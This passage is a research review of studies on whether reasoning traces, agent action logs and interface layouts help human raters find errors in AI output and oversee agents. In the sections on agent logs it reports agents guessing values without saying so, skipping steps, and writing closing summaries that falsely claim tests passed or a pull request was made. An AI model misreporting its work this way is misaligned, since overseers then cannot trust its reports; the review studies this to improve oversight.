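In the COVID-19 study, consultancy did the most harm when the consultant disagreed with people who held mainstream views. Their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

The gain from debate in the 2026 study is harder to interpret because accuracy was ten points lower before the debates than before the consultancies. Some of the increase may have been a return to a more typical score. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its own test of that increase gives a p-value of 1.0, so the claim has no statistical support.

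## Do written reasoning steps help raters find errors?

Written reasoning steps can help raters find errors. A rater who can't tell whether the answer to a long word problem is right may still notice a step that adds two numbers instead of multiplying them. But orderly steps also look like competent work, so the rater may trust the answer and miss an error.

Lim, Shin and Hong note in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) that a model's written reasoning steps may not reflect how it reached its answer. A rater who finds the steps sound has therefore checked an argument for the answer, but not necessarily the process that produced it.

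Chat products often show users only a shortened version of the model's reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users summaries, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the reasoning trace itself. A developer could show its own raters either version.

### Planted errors in short traces

Lim and colleagues compared six ways of writing out a solution to the same problem. They recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 wrote the solutions to arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and factual questions, using about four steps on average. The researchers then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Participants had to pick the faulty step or report that there was none, and the paper mentions no time limit.

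| Format | Participants who liked it best | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, with little visible reasoning | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| The majority answer from five attempts, with the level of agreement | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan-and-solve: a plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Least-to-most: a series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
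| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Plain text did best on both measures, but the percentages come from very few judgements. Each participant looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats, so each format received at most 50 judgements, split between faulty and sound traces. The 95.5% must be 21 out of 22. The false-alarm rates for plain text and plan-and-solve are consistent with 2 and 5 out of 26, and that difference could easily be chance. The gap in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance, since 57.1% is probably 12 out of 21.

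Seeing the same problem six times probably made the task easier, because a participant who had worked out the solution from one version could use it to find the error in the next. Randomizing the order spread this advantage across the formats, but a rater who sees each problem once wouldn't have it.

For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the least-to-most and template formats, so the 95.5% covers only arithmetic and logic. They also concede that their method suits direct answers poorly, because it needs a visible step to plant the error in. The 60% for direct answers is therefore weak evidence that steps are better than no steps. All the solutions came from one model, and another model's plans might be easier to check.

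Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that people did much worse with plain text than with interactive layouts. They tested 125 undergraduates on step-by-step solutions to primary-school arithmetic problems. One group read the solutions as plain text, and the others used interactive layouts. Each student judged ten solutions, each four to seven steps long, with no time limit. Nine of the ten contained a planted error.

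The plain-text group located the faulty step only 66.1% of the time. They judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, although calling every solution wrong would have scored 90%. These students saw each problem once and faced nine kinds of error, including missing steps, so 66% is a more realistic figure than 95.5% for a rater reading a short solution, though the students had no time limit.

### Liking a format and doing well with it

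Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences diverge from their performance. The vote for the best format overall doesn't show much of a divergence, since plan-and-solve won by 13 people to 11 each for plain text and least-to-most. Their more specific questions are more revealing:

| Question | Chose plain text | Chose plan-and-solve |
|---|---|---|
| Which format made errors easiest to detect? | 16 | 6 |
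| Which gave you most confidence in a decision? | 4 | 16 |

Participants seem to have known that errors were easier to notice in plain text, yet they felt surer of their decisions with plan-and-solve, where they located far fewer errors. Lim and colleagues also point out that least-to-most, the format most often chosen as best for locating errors, had the highest rate of false alarms. That choice was still reasonable, because participants located 90.5% of the planted errors with it. A developer who asks raters which screen they prefer could easily pick a worse one, and should at least ask which one helps them find mistakes.

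A visible plan may fail to help because readers still can't tell which steps to check. Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement was low for every format, from 0.11 to 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and plan-and-solve (0.26) was no better than plain text (0.30). Raters with time to check only one or two steps would often check different ones from each other.

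### Missing steps

Lim and colleagues planted only errors that a reader could point to. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also tested reasoning that left something out. Each of 800 US crowdworkers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw one picture with a short description of a social situation and an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, followed by its verdict. Workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

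The researchers created the errors by editing sound reasoning, so they knew which texts were faulty. Two people checked a sample of the edited texts and found the intended error in 95.8% of them.

| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Important step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

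Workers missed about six in ten omissions. A contradiction or an invented detail appears on the screen, but to notice an omission, a reader has to work out what the argument needed. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missed omissions may not have been mistakes. All arguments leave out obvious steps, and readers may have filled the gap without thinking anything was wrong.

The wording of the question may also matter. When Park and colleagues asked an AI judge the same general question as the workers, it caught 31% of omissions. When they told it to look for a missing premise, it caught 90%, but it also reported errors in half of the texts that had none, up from 20%. A more specific question might affect human raters similarly, but the study didn't test this.

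### Agreeing with the answer

Workers who agreed with the AI's verdict were less likely to report an error in its reasoning (a correlation of −0.29). Workers shown faulty reasoning rated their agreement at 4.08 on average if they missed the error, close to the 4.21 for sound reasoning, and at 3.30 if they reported an error.

This could mean that agreement makes people less critical, or simply that people who find an error then disagree with the verdict. Workers answered the question about errors first, which makes the second explanation quite plausible. But the researchers also varied whether the verdict was right, meaning that it matched the label in the dataset they used. That comparison does show an effect of the verdict on what people report:

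| Reasoning | Reported an error when the verdict was right | Reported an error when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Important step left out | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

A wrong verdict made workers report more errors of every kind, including errors in sound reasoning. Workers reported errors more often in contradictory reasoning than in sound reasoning, by 51 points when the verdict was right and 55 when it was wrong. For omissions, the gap shrank from 27 points to 21. A wrong verdict therefore seems to have made workers more willing to report errors, but not much better at telling faulty reasoning from sound. Their suspicion was reasonable, because a reader who is sure that a conclusion is wrong can infer that something is wrong with the argument. Some of the 27% should therefore perhaps not count as false alarms.

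Raters did not report nearly half of the contradictions when the verdict was right. A reward model trained on their labels would learn little about bad reasoning that happens to reach a good answer. This matters most if a developer wants labels on the reasoning itself.

The study also isolates tone better than the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, whose cautious answers were also shorter. Park and colleagues changed only words such as "might" and "definitely", so the length stayed almost the same. Workers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement and trust barely changed. The error-reporting rates appear to include reports about sound reasoning, since workers reported 58% of the planted errors on average and all three rates are well below that. Part of the drop for confident texts may therefore be fewer false alarms,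 although the chart of results by error type shows that tone had the largest effect on omissions.

### Does haste explain the missed errors?

If people missed errors because they rushed, removing the fastest responses should raise the detection rate. Park and colleagues say the rate stayed stable, but they don't report it before and after the removal. The appendix gives only the cutoff, which excluded responses completed in under 60 seconds, and the median time of 6.8 minutes.

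The median time is more informative than the check, because nearly seven minutes is long for one picture and one short argument, even if it includes reading the instructions. Workers also had no earlier items to tire them, so haste and fatigue are poor explanations for most of the errors they missed. Zhou's students, who had no time limit either, failed to locate a third of the planted errors.

These two studies suggest that giving raters more time would not be enough, because many people with plenty of time still don't look for a missing step or question an argument whose conclusion they accept. Deadlines may still be harmful. Neither study assigned people to different time limits, and someone can leave a page open without reading it.

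### Reasoning as persuasion

An argument can change people's minds even on questions they can answer without help. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions. The ratings shifted when people read AI-written arguments for or against an answer. This shows that people who read an argument may be swayed by it rather than just checking it, though the shifts alone don't show that they became less accurate.

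Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reasoning traces help people who can't solve a problem themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates on Prolific and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The study took each person about 20 minutes.

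| Shown with the answer (25 people each) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Separate argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces seem to have helped people recognise right answers but not catch wrong ones. People who saw a trace accepted the same share of wrong answers as people who saw only the answer. The paper concludes that traces are "persuasive but not informative", but its figures don't support this very well, because if traces had simply persuaded people, they should have accepted more wrong answers too.

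These results are uncertain because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. They could have occurred even if seeing a reasoning trace made people accept wrong answers ten percentage points more often. The main text reports no significance tests, and the gain in correct judgements from 53.8% to 60.4% could be due to chance.

The averages also hide a split between readers. After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The acceptance rates below follow from the figures that Palod and colleagues give for each group:

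| Participant's view of the full trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful (56.5% of judgements) | about 89% | about 84% |
| Not helpful (43.5%) | about 53% | about 22% |

People who found a trace helpful accepted almost every answer, right or wrong. People who didn't find it helpful caught most of the wrong answers but also rejected nearly half of the right ones. Some participants may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer, so the table doesn't prove that a convincing trace caused them to accept it. It does show that feeling you have understood the steps is a poor sign that you have checked them.

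### When traces run to a hundred steps

Most of the traces in these experiments were much shorter than those of current reasoning models, which often try an approach, abandon it and start again. Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to examine a faulty trace and describe their difficulties. Several complained that such traces were too long and repetitive and lacked a summary. Others couldn't connect conclusions to the statements that supported them, particularly when the model went back to correct itself. Some users began their search with the model's plan, while others looked for key assumptions or for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling.

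In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated DeepSeek R1's raw traces as more mentally demanding, effortful and frustrating than summaries, explanations written afterwards, or traces that an algorithm had generated to be correct. These ratings don't measure error detection, and a tiring trace could still expose an error that a summary leaves out.

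To measure the effect of length, researchers would have to plant the same error in short and long traces and compare how often people find it. Palod's experiment comes closest, because one group saw the full trace and another saw a summary. People who saw the summary made slightly fewer correct judgements, so the result doesn't suggest that shortening a trace makes errors easier to catch. But a different model wrote the summaries and may have left out the faulty steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate length.

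Reading time alone makes long traces a problem for paid raters. Zhou's plain-text group spent about 65 seconds on four to seven steps. At that pace, a 97-step trace that Chen and colleagues used would take 15 to 26 minutes.

Chen and colleagues built a tool, ReasonDiag, to help readers find errors in reasoning traces. It splits a trace into sentences, searches the web to check factual claims, and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from earlier statements. It then marks suspected errors in red on a diagram and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. One mathematics student used it on a 97-step trace of a long subtraction. She followed the red lines back from the final answer and found that the model had failed to reduce a digit after borrowing from it.

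Sixteen people tried the tool and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating faulty steps. One said that working out why a step was wrong still took a "fair amount of reasoning", and others found the diagram hard to follow when many lines crossed. Chen and colleagues claim that the tool works better than reading plain text, but they had no plain-text comparison group and report only participants' ratings and comments, not how many errors participants found. Given Lim's results on preferred formats, high ratings are weak evidence that people find more errors with the tool.

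On 13 traces averaging 156 sentences each, the tool caught 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked, but only 31% of its warnings were correct. A reader therefore has to dismiss more than two false warnings for every correct one, though checking each warning is still less work than checking every sentence. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught fewer errors (66%), but 43% of its warnings were correct, so a rater with little time might do better with GPT-5.

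## Do records of an agent's actions help raters find errors?

A reasoning trace contains only what a model wrote, whereas software records at least part of an action log. When an agent opens a page, clicks a button, runs a command or edits a file, the program running the agent can store the action and its result, often with a screenshot. Logs often also include text the agent wrote, such as its plan and a description of each step. The stored actions are good evidence of what the agent did, but the agent's descriptions can be as wrong as its final answer.

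### What a final answer can hide

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system whose agent can browse the web, run code and handle files. One task was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged 5 and 2 would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium with annual passes instead of daily tickets.

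In six of the 12 completed runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. A saving stated in dollars looks the same whether the agent found every price or guessed one. Guessing $5 too high for one child would add $20 to the calculated cost of four visits. Only three of the six affected participants noticed the guess, and none of those three got the right answer.

A final answer can also hide a skipped step, because a list doesn't show whether items are missing. Another task was to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. In most of the failed runs, the agent didn't scroll to the appetizer section, though its heading was visible.

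Unwanted side effects are a third problem. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose clean-up at the end of a session risks deleting data the user wanted to keep. A rater who sees only that the main task succeeded would have no reason to lower the agent's rating.

### Errors missed with the standard log

The aquarium task came from the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once during a one-hour session. They could read the log, look through screenshots, watch the browser live and take control of it. They were users supervising their own tasks, and they could intervene more than a rater can.

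Even so, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at listing recipes and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. Nine participants found the log's text, plans and screenshots too long, repetitive or hard to understand. Some noticed a problem but didn't act on it. For example, one saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust the result.

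The log was wrong in the failed pizza order. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and believed the log when it showed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two.

Whether some of the agent's choices were errors depended on what the user wanted. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed that the agent had guessed the price, one wanted the average, one wanted the maximum and one wanted only weekend prices. Washington state residents pay a different price, but only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived elsewhere. A rater who didn't write the request can't know which assumption its author would accept, so the rater can see an assumption in the log and still not know whether it is an error.

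All the participants had the log, so the study doesn't show how many more errors they would have missed with only the final answer.

### Three shorter views of the log

The second study tested three ways to summarise a log. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation design gave a written justification with links to screenshots. The third design listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family wanted no guest passes.

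Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged whether finished outputs were correct. They could still open the full log. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Design | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
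| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

People were most accurate with the list of requirements and assumptions, but each design was tested on its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong outputs. One unusually hard error among the flowchart tasks could explain much of the gap. People also spent over two minutes longer per task with the list than with the other designs, and they consulted the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for citations. Some of the extra accuracy may have come from the additional time and the full log.

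The gold labels were also less clear-cut than the table suggests. Participants could answer "insufficient information", and during the study the researchers realised that this was a reasonable answer for several tasks. One researcher decided which tasks these were before analysing the results.

The participants' explanations are more informative than the scores. Six of them accepted a wrong output because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it can show that the agent visited a sensible website without showing that the agent misread the page. The list of assumptions instead showed choices the participants might have disagreed with. One participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two designs seemed to express confidence in the result.

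### A new interface that found no more errors

For the third study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the full log and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks each, four with this interface and four with the standard log. Half the outputs were wrong. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per task and could search the web.

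The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, people who caught an error took 41 seconds less with the new interface, and the typical spread of individual times was about 62 seconds, which gives a g of −0.65 after the correction. The 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

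| Measure | Standard log | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when people caught the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time on all tasks | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Accuracy on all tasks | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence (1–7) when people missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

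The first three intervals include zero, so the new interface may have had no effect on time or accuracy. The clearest time saving covers only wrong outputs that people caught, and both the people and the errors may have differed between interfaces. Across all tasks, the saving was only 12 seconds.

The rise in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with either interface, so the new one didn't help them find more errors in this sample. The two extra correct judgements were on right outputs, which nobody rejected with the new interface. A larger study might find that the new interface helps or hinders error detection.

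Of the four effects, only the rise in confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. This effect is based on 11 missed errors with each interface. The calculation also treats several judgements by one person as if they came from different people, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

If the effect is real, it would matter for quality control. With the standard log, people who accepted an output had an average confidence of 5.05 when it was right and 3.64 when it was wrong, so a developer could have sent the low-confidence judgements to a second rater. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so confidence no longer distinguished correct acceptances from mistaken ones.

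Green check marks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the lists by hand and followed the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a check mark. Participants also tended to check easily verified parts, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced any difference between the interfaces.

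### What agents leave out of their own summaries

A rater with little time may read only the agent's closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared closing messages with the recorded actions in a public collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a closing message with four claims. On average, the message referred to about one action in 11.

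The researchers also had a language model try to reconstruct the types of action in each log from the message alone. It scored 0.20 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and invented actions.

These figures sound worse than they are, because any useful summary omits most actions and a rater rarely needs to know every file the agent opened. The model was also told not to guess, so it could hardly have reconstructed 59 actions from four claims. No human readers took part, so the score doesn't measure how well a rater could judge the work.

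False claims in the messages are a bigger problem. One message stated that all tests passed, but the agent had only searched for text in the test files. Another stated that the agent had created a pull request (a proposed change for other developers to review), but it had only inspected existing work. A rater could catch both false claims by checking whether the log contains the necessary command.

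It is unclear how common such claims are. A language model judged 35.3% of claims unsupported, but when the researchers checked a sample of 99 by hand, they found 63 unsupported claims, 37 of which the model had accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore treat 35.3% as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. The sample doesn't give an overall rate either, because it contained only claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. The model's errors do suggest that developers should test an automatic checker carefully before relying on it to compare summaries with logs.

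The closing messages also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from that plan (a correlation of 0.55). In those cases, a rater may read an orderly account that doesn't match what the agent did. But the method itself may produce part of this correlation, because both measures compare the same plan with the same log.

### Looking in the wrong place

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe what the developers reported as spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. A rater who receives a finished log can only do the fourth kind, reviewing the result.

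Spot checks find errors only if people check the parts that contain them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect but passed the visible checks. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

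Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had tried to check the code:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Tested a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
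| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading the code directly.

In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't expose this. A participant had to try a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero. An action log that shows passing tests has the same weakness, because it contains evidence of an error only if someone ran a test that exposes it. In five tasks, participants produced such evidence but misread it.

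Participants who fixed the defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. The longer figure includes time spent fixing the code, so the difference doesn't show that extra time would have helped the others. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

Other evidence also suggests that people don't always act on a problem they can see. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people used four strategies to supervise agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at correcting problematic actions once these were visible.

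Logs can also leave too much of the checking to the person who reads them. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agent's activity, but only four clearly showed an independent check of its work. These counts don't show how often real systems lack such checks, because the researchers chose documents with detailed descriptions and companies may have controls they don't publish.

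### Selecting the evidence automatically

Software could read the log first and show the rater only the decisions worth checking, along with the relevant records. Sun and colleagues built a method that uses a fixed procedure, not a language model, to group a log's records by activity, linking each request to the agent's actions and their results. A language model then reads the grouped records, names the decisions a user should check and cites the evidence for each.

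One test used 100 real coding sessions. The gold label was usually a decision the user later objected to, and the model saw only what happened before the objection. Seven of eight models named the decision more accurately with the grouped records. However, the best score was 0.52 out of 1 with the records grouped and 0.51 without grouping, so grouping mostly helped weaker models. All eight improved on at least one measure of finding the supporting evidence.

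The gold labels include only problems that users noticed and complained about, so an unnoticed decision, like the guessed youth price in half of the affected aquarium runs, would not be among them. The scores measure the models' performance, and the paper doesn't test whether the selected evidence helps people judge an agent's work more accurately. If a rater reads only the selection, an error that the model misses becomes harder to find.

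### How long it takes to annotate a log

Datasets of human-annotated logs show roughly how long a thorough check takes. For *TRAIL* (2025), annotators with expertise in computer science took 30 to 40 minutes per log and earned $12.66 for each, or about $19 to $25 an hour. According to *AgentCompass* (2025), the TRAIL dataset has 148 logs with 1,987 recorded steps, and 575 of those steps contain at least one error. Checking every log once would take 74 to 99 hours. The annotators had to locate and classify errors, which is more work than choosing the better of two outputs, but they still spent at least ten times as long on each log as the three-minute deadline in Google's 2023 instructions.

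*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) reports that three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on Who&When, a dataset of failed runs by teams of AI agents. They had to find the step that caused each failure. If an agent failed to find something online, the annotators had to visit the websites themselves to check whether the information was there. A rater would have to do the same to tell whether the aquarium's youth price was unavailable or the agent had missed it.

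Even this much time doesn't guarantee consistent labels. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that TRAIL's annotators marked related errors in different kinds of steps, and that some of their explanations contradicted the text they had marked. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), several people annotated 289 logs and disagreed about whether some steps were failures. The researchers kept these differences as legitimate points of view. Keeping them makes sense when a run has several plausible causes of failure, but a developer who needs a single label still has to choose one.

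Agreement can be fairly high when annotators know where to start. Annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) began with a failing test and worked backwards, asking at each point which earlier step had caused the problem. Two people who independently annotated the same logs agreed well on the critical step (kappa 0.73). But the annotators had also written the paper, and they already knew that the run had failed, whereas a rater deciding whether a run succeeded has no failing test to start from.

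### Logs and training

None of these studies trained a model on labels that raters made with and without action logs, so they can't show whether logs lead to better-behaved agents. The argument from partial observability is a reason to expect a benefit, but only if raters notice the relevant entry and change their labels because of it.

Raters also need labels that can record the errors they find. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling individual steps in agent logs, points out that a single label for a whole run counts it as a success if the answer is correct. An agent that guessed a price correctly would earn the same reward as one that looked it up. Labels for each step could distinguish the two, but they take longer to make. To save time, the tool also has a language model label the steps, using the same questions as the human annotator. If annotators see those labels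 before deciding, they may defer to them, as the NIST judges seem to have done with GPT-4o's labels.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning raters to judge the same runs with or without the log, training one agent on each set of labels, and counting how often each agent guesses values, skips steps or conceals failures on new tasks.

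## Can the same material be arranged so that raters catch more?

The additions described so far give raters more to read. A designer can also keep the content much the same and change its layout or the order in which raters read, mark and decide. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that researchers often treat such choices as an implementation detail. Shi compares three interfaces for rating language models, two of which show plain text. One of those two, the InstructGPT ranking screen, produces more labels per reading (nine ranked responses give 36 pairs), but it doesn't help a rater notice a false claim.

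A better-organised screen may not expose more errors, as the list of requirements and assumptions for agents showed.

### Splitting responses into claims

The third interface is DxHF, which Shi and colleagues built to make two long responses easier to compare. GPT-4 splits each sentence into single claims, keeping the original words where possible. For example, "Jackson, a singer, starred in *Moonwalker*, released in 1983" would become three claims. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the conversation, and the screen shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two responses, with a keyword on each line. Raters can still read the original texts, and they can collapse the claims.

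Shi and colleagues first tried the idea on simulated raters, using 50 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset. A language model scored each response for helpfulness, either as a whole or claim by claim. A Boltzmann formula then turned the scores into choices, with varying amounts of random error. Simulated raters that used claims, relevance and links matched the dataset's labels most often at every level of error.

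The scoring may account for some of this advantage. The paper describes averaging the claim scores, but its equation adds them up. Suppose every claim in response A scores 0.7 and every claim in B scores 0.6. If the whole responses also score 0.7 and 0.6, the gap is 0.1, and a simulated rater with β = 1 picks A about 52% of the time. If each response has ten claims and the scores are added, the gap is 1, and the same rater picks A 73% of the time without judging any claim more accurately. If the researchers ran the equation as printed, the simulation is weak evidence for splitting text.

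The main study had 160 participants from Prolific, all native English speakers. Each made five choices with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side screen, and the whole study took about half an hour. The researchers mention no time limit, but they excluded people who answered in under ten seconds. Participants chose the response they thought more helpful, and a choice counted as correct if it matched the label in Anthropic's dataset.

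Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% with the ordinary screen (p = 0.029), a gain of 4.7 points, or about one more match in every 21 choices. Participants took 18 seconds longer per choice on average. When the researchers left out people who rated their certainty at 5 out of 5, 138 participants remained and the gain was 6.4 points (p = 0.006). The layout may have influenced this larger gain by affecting who remained, because people rated their certainty on the same screens that the study was comparing.

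The study also used only ten pairs of responses. The p-values show that the gain is unlikely to come from chance differences between people, but ten other pairs might have given a different result.

The gain from DxHF is in agreement with an earlier crowd, not in factual accuracy. Shi and colleagues say that it made choices less variable and closer to the consensus, which is useful only if the consensus is right. They also removed questions that needed specialist knowledge, where raters are most likely to miss errors.

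A smaller study tested which features mattered. Thirty-six people judged three pairs with each of three versions:

| Version | Matches with the dataset | Average usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 66.7% (72 of 108) | 4.31 |
| Without links | 65.7% (71 of 108) | 3.94 |
| Without fading | 63.0% (68 of 108) | 3.81 |

The percentages correspond to a difference of at most four choices between the versions, and the researchers report no significance test for accuracy. Participants rated the full version as more useful (p = 0.02), but it is unclear whether they judged any more accurately with it.

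Most comments on DxHF were positive, but some participants found the extra material distracting on simple questions. One participant warned that analysing claims separately could mislead a rater who didn't also read the whole text. The researchers agree that the design suits factual comparisons better than judgements of tone, style or coherence.

### When the error is in a faded claim

DxHF fades claims that are less relevant to the question, but relevance has little to do with whether a claim is true. If the question is "Who is Michael Jackson?", the claim that he was a singer would probably score higher than a false release date for *Moonwalker*. The false date could then appear in pale grey, where a hurried rater is less likely to check it.

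Suppose an answer has 20 claims, one of them false, and the rater has time to check six. Without fading, a rater who picks claims at random has a 30% chance of checking the false one. If the screen fades eight claims and the rater picks the six only from the other 12, the chance rises to 50% when the false claim is among the 12 and falls to zero when it is among the faded eight. If the error is equally likely to be in any claim, the overall chance is still 30%.

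Fading by relevance can therefore help raters catch the errors that matter most to the question, but it can also make them miss errors elsewhere. Google's guidelines treated the *Moonwalker* date as minor, which suggests that some developers would accept this. Fading would be a bad choice for an answer about how lisinopril works that mentions a dangerous dose in passing. Shi and colleagues planted no errors in any of their tests, so their results can't show how often people miss errors in faded claims.

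The links may be more useful for checking facts. If one response dates the film to 1983 and the other to 1988, a link makes it obvious that at least one date is wrong. But if both responses give 1983, raters may take the link as confirmation. That could happen often when one model wrote both responses.

### Marking passages before choosing

Another approach leaves the text unchanged and has raters mark it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave four annotators pairs of responses to demanding questions about a document. The annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for each, and then chose the better response. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked passages per response.

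Choosing with marking took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for an ordinary choice. The researchers suggest that marking adds so little time because choosing is already hard and raters have to find reasons anyway. Both times are more than twice the three-minute deadline in Google's 2023 instructions, so marking might be a heavier burden for raters with that deadline.

It is unclear whether marking led to better choices, because the researchers had no gold labels and report no agreement figure for choices made without marking. With marking, agreement on the choices was moderate (kappa 0.47), while agreement on which passages to mark was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to varied preferences and note that nobody told the annotators to mark everything. This is reasonable for style, but if one annotator marks a factual error and three do not, the other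 three more likely missed it.

The instructions made such misses more likely. They told annotators to read each response carefully but to "briefly skim" the source document. Yet the reasons annotators could tick for disliking a passage included factual errors and misrepresentation of the source. An annotator who had skimmed the source could tick these only if they had happened to see the relevant line or already knew the fact.

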